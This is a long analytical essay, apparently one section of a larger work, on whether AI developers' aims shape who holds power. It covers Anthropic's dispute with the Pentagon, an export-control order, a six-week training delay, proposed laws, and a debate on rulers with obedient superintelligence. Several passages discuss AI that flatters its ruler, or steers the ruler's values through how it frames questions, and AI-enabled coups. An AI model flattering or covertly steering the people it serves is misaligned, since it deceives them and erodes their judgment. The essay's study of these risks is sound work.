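OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, so the Pentagon still had a leading developer to work with. The deal alone does not show that OpenAI agreed to the two uses that Anthropic had refused. If OpenAI accepted any lawful use, the Pentagon took less than a day to get the permission that Anthropic had withheld. The Pentagon's reasons for blacklisting Anthropic look weaker if OpenAI kept similar limits, because the Pentagon evidently accepted them.

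A company's refusal prevents a customer from using AI for a given purpose only if everyone else who could supply it refuses too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three other companies have good enough models and that each would independently refuse a given use with probability 0.7. Anthropic's refusal then stops the Pentagon with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%. If the other three see what happened to Anthropic and each company's chance of refusing falls to 0.5, this drops to $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. A government can therefore benefit from publicly punishing one company even if that company never gives in.

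The calculation assumes that the companies decide separately. If they agreed on common limits, or their staff all objected to the same thing, a refusal would hold more often. The calculation also leaves out the work and time needed to replace a model already in use. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to do this.

If Anthropic had cared only about revenue, it would probably have accepted the new term in February and avoided what it says were billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon would then have had one more supplier without limits. Whether Americans would have faced more surveillance depends on the Pentagon's plans and on the other suppliers, so the direct effect of Anthropic's scruples may have been small.

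The legal effect was larger. If Anthropic had given in, it would have had nothing to sue over, and there would have been no August ruling. Lin held that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed the government to impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticizing its views. Other companies, including those with worse motives, can cite that ruling even if Anthropic later abandons its own limits. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer's intention affected the distribution of power, because the intention helped produce a legal check that doesn't depend on Anthropic keeping it.

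But the same refusal led to the September decision, which makes the next refusal riskier. If the full court leaves that decision in place, Anthropic's stand may have weakened suppliers who want to set limits on the Pentagon and strengthened companies that only want to criticize it. Anthropic meant to protect its two prohibitions, but it could not choose what precedent the courts would set.

### The export-control order

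In June 2026 the government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, in an order that affected Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then temporarily switched off both models for everyone, three days after launching Fable.

A company that serves a model over the internet often can't tell at once which users are foreign, so the quickest safe way to comply with an export rule is to shut everyone out. That would explain why Americans lost access too.

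The general case for such controls is that a model that is good at programming or biology may also help a hostile state attack computer networks or develop weapons, and that nobody can take back help it has already given. Developers usually reply that their own safeguards block most misuse and that a sudden shutdown hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. Both arguments can be sound, and which is stronger depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The developer knows the most about the model's abilities and safeguards, but it also earns money for as long as the model stays on.

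Anthropic's aims made little difference once the order arrived. A greedy company would have wanted to keep selling Fable, and a very cautious one might have welcomed the pause, but either would have had to comply or break the law. Aims mattered more beforehand, when Anthropic decided whether to launch. After the order, they could affect whether Anthropic negotiated, changed its product or sued, but a company cannot lift an export restriction by itself.

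The order shows that the government can stop a company from supplying a model, even one that runs on the company's own servers, at least for a time. To get a different model built, the government would need other legal powers and the cooperation of engineers. Hegseth had run into the same limit when he could push Claude out of the Pentagon but didn't get a version without the two prohibitions.

The veto also gave ordinary people no control. Fable's users benefited from it for three days but had no say in whether they kept it. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have recalled the copies, which is why a government worried about misuse might act before a release.

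These conflicts also give a listed company reasons to avoid further ones. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes toward it could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning that the company's position on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so these warnings are not forecasts. Still, shareholders who have read them may prefer a chief executive who refuses the government less often.

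### A training delay of at least six weeks

Competitors can undo a developer's choice without giving anyone an order. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

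The six-week pause in pretraining was probably a real sacrifice. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the pause would use up nearly half its lead.

The delay may make much less difference to the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the model it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

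Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run can set its progress back by only a few days, because its research did not stop. Its staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, so the company loses only the extra progress that the new model would have made possible.

A simplified calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows how this works. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction $x$, and the company gets it $D$ days late. During those $D$ days the company does $D$ days' worth of research at the old speed, which would have taken only $D/(1+x)$ days with the new model. The resulting delay is

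$$D - \frac{D}{1+x} = \frac{Dx}{1+x}.$$

With $D = 42$, a delay of two to three days corresponds to a new model that speeds up research by about 5 to 8%. A 50% speedup would make the delay 14 days, and a doubling of speed would make it 21 days. The delay therefore depends heavily on how much better the next model would be at AI research than the current one.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models. He proposes that the law require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effects of these waiting periods. Gould and Bostock (2026) also estimate them, using the AI Futures Project's model, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

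| Measure | What it postpones | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
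| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay because it applies to each new model, so the lost time adds up, while the pretraining delay happens only once. These estimates are medians with wide ranges. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

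The estimate of two to three days would be too low if Anthropic also slowed its research in other ways. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But if another company is two months behind and does not slow down, Anthropic can postpone a dangerous capability by at most two months.

Postponing dangerous capabilities was also only part of the delay's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, the benefit could be large even though those capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. On these figures, if Anthropic had cared only about speed, the capabilities would have arrived two or three days earlier and it would have trained its next model with weaker security. The weaker security may matter more than the lost days, but nobody has quantified its effect.

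### Asking for laws that bind everyone

One remedy is for rivals to slow down together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures. But he points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models more capable. The limits would also be voluntary, so any company could drop them.

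Amodei wants legislation. His November essay, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside every frontier company.
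- A speed limit, such as the 60- to 90-day wait, would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- Government and industry would pace the advance of the frontier more generally.

The government could also block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for this, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states may exceed.

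These rules would reduce Amodei's own power. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but that promise applies only if its leaders change their own minds. Under his proposals, an agency could stop Anthropic while its leaders still thought they were right, which would give the public a share of control.

Anthropic's example may also have influenced its rivals. Amodei says he asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few did so, he says, those companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. One company's aims could plausibly change another's conduct this way, though the evidence is Amodei's recollection. In September he committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators with employee-like access, and the White House accord that month advocated similar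 steps for the whole industry. The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the accord, but doesn't prove that it did.

Altman and Musk quickly supported Dario Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, while the Trump White House pushed back, as Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. As the title suggests, Goertzel doubts that Amodei meant the call seriously. Rivals risk little by supporting a slowdown before anyone drafts a law, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept one.

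Amodei's proposals might achieve less than he hopes even if Congress passed all of them. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, he wants to pause AI research and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, largely for the reasons he gives for building AI at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

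### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Amodei says Anthropic has heard the accusation before. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can gain from strict rules that hurt smaller competitors more. In an invented example, if testing and evaluators cost each company $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. The large company might ask for strict rules out of concern for the public, self-interest or both.

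We can learn more from the content of the proposals than from guesses about motives. The parts with fixed costs, such as testing, fit the charge best. The waiting period fits it less well, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, which the leading companies build first. Letting states pass stricter laws fits it badly, since a company that wanted convenient rules would normally prefer one weak federal law that overrode them. A lawmaker could keep the useful parts and answer most of the charge by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

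The companies could still capture the agency later, through the people who apply the law. The agency would need experts, many of whom would have worked at the companies or hope to work there, and the companies would know more about their models than the agency did. Heavy fines would weaken Karpf's objection to Anthropic's evaluators but not remove it.

The Pentagon dispute suggests the opposite danger. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model, and Lin found that this same government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. An administration could use a vague standard such as "unacceptable risk" against a company that annoyed it and go easy on one that it liked. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgments because risk assessment is still crude, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Much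 would therefore depend on easily neglected details, such as whether the agency had to publish its reasons and how quickly a company could appeal. In August, Lin could reject the government's explanation partly because officials had to submit the record behind their decision, which she found "slim".

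## What a well-meaning person or group would do with unchecked power

Courts, agencies and rivals can't correct a developer that can ignore them. Suppose a few people have won a race or carried out an AI-enabled coup, so that they command obedient AI far more capable than any human and nobody can overrule or remove them. The earlier numerical illustration assumed that well-meaning rulers would then spread power widely nine times out of ten. But they might instead keep their power and use it kindly, so that everyone else shares in the benefits but not the control.

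### The debate between Herd and cousin_it

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and a writer known as cousin_it debated how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people. Each drafted a statement in private, sent it to the other, and revised it to hold up better against the other's arguments. After about ten rounds over about a month, they agreed to stop and published their final statements, still disagreeing. This method gives both sides time to drop weak points and answer obvious objections, but it doesn't produce new evidence. Both writers would prefer that nobody built powerful AI, or that it acted on good values instead of obeying particular people.

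Herd thinks most people are basically good, meaning they wish others more good than ill. On this view, past rulers behaved badly largely because they had to fight for power and feared being killed or tortured if they lost it. Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be truly safe for the first time in history, and could make everybody else rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd also expects people to improve in good circumstances, so over decades or centuries, secure power "probably purifies" whoever holds it.

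Herd thinks better information would also help, because much of the suffering under dictators came from incompetence. For example, a Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. An honest and very capable adviser would have warned against the plan.

cousin_it counters that rulers have usually treated people worse when those people were less able to hold them accountable. Even a ruler who wanted to do good could force a religion or an ideology on everyone. A wise AI might object, but rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. cousin_it cites as an example the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic let it use Claude without restrictions. With a flattering AI, a ruler's sense of morality could drift until other people seemed less important or less real.

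If several rulers compete, cousin_it adds, those who spend resources on ordinary people will lose to those who don't. How much this matters depends on how much they give away. Suppose two rulers' economies would each double every year if they reinvested everything. If one ruler gave away 10% of each year's growth and the other gave away nothing, the first ruler's economy would be little more than a third the size of the second's after 20 years. If the first ruler gave away only 1%, the economy would be about 10% smaller. A ruler who gave away a little might therefore survive a fairly long competition, unless even a slight disadvantage meant defeat. Herd agrees that competition makes rulers worse and concludes that a single ruler, or a small group sharing one AI, would be safer than several rivals.

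### Leopold II and the motive of profit

King Leopold II of Belgium is cousin_it's best example, because he ruled two peoples at the same time. He shared power with a parliament in Belgium, but from 1885 to 1908 he personally controlled the Congo Free State without that check. His agents there used hostage-taking, mutilation and killing to make people gather rubber. Leopold had presented the venture as a humanitarian effort to fight the slave trade.

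Comparing Leopold's rule of Belgium with his rule of the Congo comes close to the comparison we want, because the same person ruled under two different power structures. But unlike the Belgians, the Congolese lived far away from him, were targets of European racism, and lived where he could profit from forced labor. Herd stresses the profit. A ruler with superintelligent AI would not need human labor, so the motive for the worst abuses would be gone.

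That reply is only partly convincing. As cousin_it points out, the early United States did not need the labor of Native Americans either, and it treated them terribly. Herd answers, correctly, that the settlers wanted the land, but people will still occupy land and use energy that an AI economy could use for other things. The conflict would disappear only if the ruler had so much of everything that other people's share no longer mattered. Herd expects such abundance, while cousin_it thinks that competition can use up any amount of resources.

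We can write Herd's argument about cheap generosity as a condition. Let $B$ be the benefit of some act to other people, $c$ its cost to the ruler, and $w$ the weight that the ruler gives to other people's welfare relative to their own. The ruler helps when

$$wB > c.$$

A ruler who weighs other people's welfare at $w = 0.001$ of their own would help only if others gained more than a thousand times what the ruler lost. Herd argues that Russian landowners were mostly selfish rather than sadistic. On this account, their $w$ was small but positive, and they kept their serfs poor because freeing them was expensive. Herd admits to knowing about the period only from asking two AI models, so this is weak historical evidence. If AI brings $c$, the ruler's loss from helping, close to zero, even a small $w$ is enough for the ruler to help.

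However, $c$ includes everything the ruler gives up, not only material things. A ruler who enjoys deference loses something when people are free to mock them, and one who believes that a faith saves souls loses a great deal by tolerating unbelief. AI makes food and houses cheaper but does not reduce these losses. Herd's argument is therefore much stronger for prosperity than for freedom.

### What Herd's estimates mean

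Herd gives a 90 to 99% chance of good or very good outcomes if one powerful person gains secure control of superintelligent AI, and a 1 to 10% chance of very bad ones. These are personal judgments. Herd says the uncertainty is large and has found almost no other careful work on the question.

The very bad cases come mainly from rulers who are cruel or have no empathy. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people wish others more harm than good, but that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. If 1% of people were dangerous in this way and they were ten times as likely as others to reach the top, the chance that a given ruler was one of them would be

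$$\frac{0.01 \times 10}{0.01 \times 10 + 0.99} \approx 9\%.$$

The factor of ten is invented, but with it, Herd's upper figure follows from assuming that the contest for power favors the wrong people, without a bleak view of human nature. With a factor of 30, the chance would be about 23%, well outside Herd's range.

A small group could reduce this risk. If each of five rulers independently had a 5% chance of being dangerous and they decided by majority vote, the chance of dangerous people controlling the vote would be only about 0.1%. In practice, people who seize power choose colleagues who resemble them, so the chances would not be independent, and one member might push out the rest. Herd therefore prefers a group only if its members could not use the AI against each other.

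Herd calls an outcome good if both the people living in it and thoughtful people today would strongly approve of it. A permanent, benevolent dictatorship could meet that standard. Someone who thinks people should have a say in how they are governed could accept all of Herd's predictions and still put the chance of a good outcome far below 90%.

### Comfort and the ruler's advisers

A commenter on the debate doubted that comfort makes people better. Moral progress often begins with something unpleasant, such as a failure, an argument or a feeling that one's life has gone wrong, and a ruler with unlimited entertainment could avoid all of these. The commenter compared such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish and faces only the challenges they ask for, an upbringing we would not expect to produce a wise adult.

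Herd does expect the ruler to face criticism and to ask the AI whether the critics are right. With centuries available, the ruler would need to become curious only once. The commenter replied that the ruler might make some other drastic request first, such as a change to their own mind that removed the curiosity. Suppose that each year there is a chance $p$ that the ruler begins serious reflection and a chance $r$ that they do something irreversible that prevents it. The chance that reflection comes first is then

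$$\frac{p}{p+r},$$

however long the ruler lives. If $p$ is 5% and $r$ is 1%, it is 83%, but if both are 5%, it is only 50%. Unlimited time therefore helps only to the extent that the ruler avoids permanent mistakes.

Herd replied to this commenter that nobody would have to change their values, because the average person's values would already produce good results if that person had great power and intelligence. This claim is simpler than the one in the debate, but it leaves out the later improvement that Herd had relied on there. Herd had accepted that the contest for power selects worse people and makes them worse, and needed the improvement to outweigh this. Without it, the result depends on how much goodwill survives the contest.

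The same commenter also objected that the AI would influence the ruler's views through how it framed questions. An AI that likes logical consistency might point out contradictions in what the ruler had said and lead them toward a philosophy of helping everyone. A different AI could truthfully tell the ruler that they would feel more fulfilled if they studied Confucianism or Christianity, and lead them toward different views. Neither AI would have to lie or disobey. The developer could then affect the future through the AI's habits of conversation, perhaps without meaning to.

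Herd and cousin_it also disagree about flattery. Herd concedes that current AI flatters its users a lot, but argues that a superintelligence must be good at telling truth from fantasy, so it would not flatter by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But an AI can know the truth and still not tell it, if its training rewarded pleasing answers. Herd also acknowledges that leaders tend to avoid people who raise uncomfortable questions, and may tell their AI not to raise them either. cousin_it seems to have the better argument here, because even a well-meaning ruler can prefer a pleasant adviser.

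### Experiments on power and selfishness

Psychologists can study unchecked power only on a small scale, for example by giving people control over other people's money. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments with students at a Swiss business school. A leader chose how much money to pay themselves and their followers, who were anonymous and had no say. The default choice gave the leader slightly more than each follower. A selfish choice gave the leader 50 points more but cost the followers 60 in total, and some leaders also had a very selfish choice that gave them 150 more and cost the followers 180.

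In the first experiment, each of the 162 leaders had one or three followers and three or four options. The fourth option was the very selfish one. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later reused the game with students at another European university and analyzed the choices of 149 leaders. The table compares how often leaders made a selfish or very selfish choice. The figures for the first experiment are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the repeat are simple shares.

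| Leader's power | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Even the effect of options is somewhat fragile, since it stopped being statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders they had excluded because the sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. The researchers suggest that leaders may hold back when they can work out who their followers are. If so, a ruler of billions might hold back less, because they would never meet most of the people affected.

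The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is more directly relevant to good intentions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% a more generous option and only 3% the selfish one, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. All began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after another five rounds they also received the very selfish option. Leaders earned $59 on average, which is a lot for a student experiment.

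Among the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, only 13 of the 67 with extra power (19%) avoided selfish choices throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 44 of the 94 without it (47%). The rest broke a rule they had just endorsed. Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test started out less selfish, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power. That effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone.

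These leaders were safe because their followers could not punish them, no rival could replace them and nobody knew who they were. Fear and insecurity, which Herd blames for much of the cruelty in history, therefore cannot explain why they took more. Greed can explain it, and the game rewarded greed because leaders could gain only at their followers' expense. Herd's ruler would face no such trade-off over material goods. The experiment counts against the idea that security is enough to make people generous, but it doesn't test how people act when generosity requires almost no sacrifice.

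The experiment also doesn't clearly separate power from temptation. The very selfish option gave leaders more discretion, but it also tripled what they could gain by being selfish. And because the researchers kept the total damage constant, a leader with three followers took only 20 points from each, instead of 60 from a single follower, which may have felt less harmful. Giurge and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Handgraaf and colleagues in which power made people more selfish, but less so when the other person was completely powerless. This gives Herd some support, because people can apparently feel responsible for someone who depends on them completely.

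### Whether power brings out good character

Other research suggests that power makes good people better. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, which is how important being caring, fair and so on is to someone's sense of self. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they tested 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some of the undergraduates wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. Taking more points improved their odds in a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, the researchers would cancel the lottery.

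Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. In the survey of working adults, assertive people were more likely than passive ones to admit cheating their employer if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. DeCelles and colleagues explain this by proposing that feeling powerful raises moral awareness in people with a strong moral identity and lowers it in the rest.

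If this is right, a ruler's character matters even more than it seems, because power exaggerates it. But remembering power is different from having it. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast et al., 2021) compared the two in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Participants who wrote about power were more likely to guess what the researchers expected, and may have acted accordingly. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but had no significant effect on choices with real consequences. The experiment tested risk-taking rather than selfishness, so it doesn't refute the finding about moral identity. Still, a student who values being good and has just written about power might easily guess that the right thing is to take less.

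Other results in this field have also replicated only in part or not at all. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated a 113-person experiment with 295 people. The original experiment had distinguished influence over others from freedom from others' influence. The replication reproduced only part of its findings on stereotyping and none of its findings on how readily people take action. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two preregistered replications of well-known field studies from 2012, which had found that people of higher social status behave less ethically. Neither replication found this pattern. Status is not the same as power, but Bendahan and colleagues had cited the 2012 research in arguing that power corrupts.

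Power may corrupt people by changing how they see themselves. University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best score for leadership, but made only half of them the boss of a group task. The researchers attribute the corrupting effect of power to increased narcissism. This resembles the drift toward self-importance that cousin_it predicts over a reign, though the experiment covered only a single session.

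These experiments are weak evidence of how a ruler would behave after a century. The participants were mostly students who briefly had power over small sums of money and then went home as equals. Someone who has fought for years to control AI may be more ruthless than a randomly chosen student, or more committed to a cause. Still, it seems reasonable to conclude that people often break rules they sincerely endorse when they can gain by it and nobody can stop them. There isn't enough evidence to claim that power reliably makes people worse, or that it reliably strengthens good character.

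### When instructions run out

Even a ruler who stays kind has to get the AI to do what they mean. Suppose the ruler tells an obedient AI to end hunger within a year. The AI could seize farmland, kill most livestock to save grain, or move villages closer to ports. The ruler never said whether any of this was acceptable. They could add that the AI must respect property and not force people to move, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a landowner who lets crops rot, or a village that a flood will soon cut off.

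The ruler can't answer every such question personally without giving up the speed that makes the AI useful, so the AI has to guess. If it makes 1,000 important decisions and guesses correctly 99% of the time, it will still do about ten things the ruler would have forbidden. Many of these mistakes could be reversible. But the ruler may not know they object to something until they see it, which could be too late to save a forest or a language.

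A more capable AI would predict the ruler's answers better, but the ruler has no settled answer to some questions. People contradict themselves, and their answers change with the wording of the question. They give orders while drunk or angry and regret them the next day. An AI that obeys every order immediately will sometimes destroy things the ruler cares about. If it instead waits for the ruler to calm down, it is deciding which of the ruler's wishes count.

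The AI also changes the ruler by talking to them. It could make its task easier by encouraging simple wishes that it can satisfy quickly, which might make the ruler lazier and more impulsive. To avoid this, it would need some idea of the person the ruler wants to be. A philosophical version of this is coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky meant it for all of humanity, but the AI here would apply it to one person or a small group.

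The distinction between intent-aligned and value-aligned AI blurs when an AI serves a ruler's considered values, because it must sometimes refuse the ruler's orders and needs its own standards to decide when. A ruler who prefers an AI that agrees with them may remove those standards, and then the ruler's original good intentions no longer restrain their later orders.

Other people's wishes are even harder to get right, because the AI would learn about them mainly to serve the ruler. An elected government that misjudges what its citizens want can lose a lawsuit or an election, but a ruler nobody can remove will fix such a mistake only if they notice it and care enough to do so. Herd lists uncorrected mistakes like this among the main risks of a basically good ruler, who might, for example, fail to recognize that some AI systems can suffer and never reconsider.

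## Whether to seek a share of control: the arguments for and against

If well-meaning rulers can make mistakes that nobody else can fix, everyone else has a reason to want a say. But a say can also do harm by blocking good decisions, putting dangerous technology into careless hands or bringing another competitor into the race. How the benefits and harms compare depends a lot on what kind of say people ask for.

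### Charity and bargaining power

Like Drago and Laine, cousin_it expects that once AI replaces workers and soldiers, ordinary people will get only what the powerful choose to give them. A share of control would give them something to bargain with again.

Another writer replied to cousin_it that governments already support many people they don't need, such as welfare recipients and prisoners. This counts against the idea that people always starve once they stop being useful. But welfare recipients can vote, and courts protect prisoners under laws that elected politicians passed. These institutions developed while rulers needed the public, and nobody knows whether they would survive if that need disappeared.

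Optimists also argue that charity would be ample. If AI makes the world vastly richer, the owners of AI could give away 1% of their wealth and hardly notice. Suppose the economy becomes $G$ times as large as today's, the population stays the same, and the owners divide a fraction $a$ of output equally among everyone else. Each person then receives $aG$ times today's average income. If $a$ is 1%, each person would receive ten times today's average in an economy a thousand times as large, about today's average in one a hundred times as large, and only a tenth of it in one ten times as large. The claim is therefore plausible for the distant future but much less so for the years when people first lose their wages.

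cousin_it's answer is that charity isn't the only urge the powerful have. Some also enjoy lording it over others, and more power gives them more ways to do it. Some people would end up in pleasant places run by kind owners, and many others in places run by someone less kind. The arithmetic of the 1% works here too. In an economy a thousand times larger than ours, an owner who spent 0.1% on dominating people would be spending as much as the whole world now produces. Nor does generosity cancel domination, since a ruler can feed people well and still make them kneel.

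Herd agrees that a secure ruler might still crave admiration but thinks the easiest way to win it is to make people's lives better. The ruler could also have the AI make everyone admire them, which Herd says need not be very harmful in itself. Many people would find being made to admire a ruler much worse than being poor, and they would still disagree with Herd even if the ruler were generous enough to make everyone rich.

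### Mill and the good despot

Generous rulers may also fail to understand what other people need. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people's interests are secure only when they can stand up for those interests themselves. His example was the British Parliament, which had no working-class members. Mill believed that its members sincerely wanted to help workers and made real sacrifices for them. But he thought almost every leading member was convinced that employers were entirely right about strikes, because none of them had ever looked at the question as a worker would. He concluded that "no intention, however sincere" makes it safe to tie the hands of the people it is supposed to protect.

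Mill also considered the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He first objected that such a ruler would have to be all-seeing, with only 24 hours a day to supervise a whole country. AI could largely remove that difficulty. But Mill rejected the arrangement even if the difficulty were solved, because one active mind would be managing the affairs of a passive people. Few people think hard about public questions if their conclusions can't affect anything, and he expected their moral concern to shrink along with their responsibilities.

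This prediction is open to doubt, because people under a kind ruler could still do science, raise children and run a football club, and many citizens of democracies think little about politics. Herd remarks that even in a democracy people don't really have much say, or feel that they do. That is true of a single voter, who almost never decides an election, but Mill's argument about protection applies to groups. A government that neglects a million pensioners may be voted out.

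A despot could try to keep the people from becoming passive by allowing a free press and elected councils while retaining final authority. Mill thought this would only postpone the problem. Once most people opposed some policy, the ruler would have to either suppress them or give way and so stop being a despot. If the ruler tried to suppress them, Mill expected the people to win eventually. Against an obedient AI army they might not, so their freedom would last only as long as the ruler tolerated it.

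Mill accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom. This is a useful standard for judging a developer that asks for control only until the dangerous period is over. Such a developer should be using its power to ensure that others can remove it, and outsiders can check whether it is.

### What famines show

Famines let us test whether people are safer when they have a say in government. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, reports that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argues that famines are easy to prevent if a government tries, for example by giving poor people paid work so that they can buy food, and that elections and newspapers force it to try. In China's famine of 1958 to 1961, nearly 30 million people died while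 the government kept disastrous policies in place for three years, with no opposition party or free press to criticize them.

cousin_it uses India to argue for spreading power. Under British rule, famines regularly killed millions, and cousin_it says that with independence they stopped instantly and never happened again. India is an especially interesting case because Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, did not think that his argument for self-government applied there yet. Sen supports much of cousin_it's claim. The last famine under the British was in 1943, four years before independence. But he credits the change to elections and a free press, not to independence alone. China governed itself too, and had the largest famine on record. Taking power away from foreigners is therefore not enough if a few local rulers keep it.

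"Never happened again" is also too strong. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) examines the Indian state of Bihar, where the authorities declared a famine in April 1967 after a severe drought. One survey found that average intake had fallen from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. In the worst areas, farmers still had 1,840 but laborers only 1,210. Bihar's death rate that year was 13.9 per thousand, compared with a normal rate of about 10.

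An extra 3.9 deaths per thousand is terrible, but China's famine was worse. Myhrvold-Hanssen puts the Chinese deaths at between 16.5 and 29.5 million. In a population of about 650 million, that is roughly 8 to 15 extra deaths per thousand a year for three years, across a whole country rather than one state. Bihar is a counterexample to the claim that democracy always prevents famine, but the weaker claim that democracy limits famine is still fairly plausible.

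Sudan looks like a worse case for Sen, since it had competitive elections and a free press when an exceptionally severe famine struck the south in 1986–89. But southerners had too few seats in the National Assembly, and the newspapers largely ignored them. Mill described something similar in Parliament. A country can be democratic overall and still neglect people with little political influence, so it matters who holds the shares of control as well as how many shares there are.

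What this implies about a ruler with superintelligent AI is less clear. In Sen's explanation, newspapers tell a government about hunger and elections give it a reason to act. An honest AI could supply the information better than any newspaper. It couldn't make the ruler care, but a ruler would need to care only a little if relief cost almost nothing. A free press and elections would matter most where the ruler's own project was causing the harm, as in China's famine, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake.

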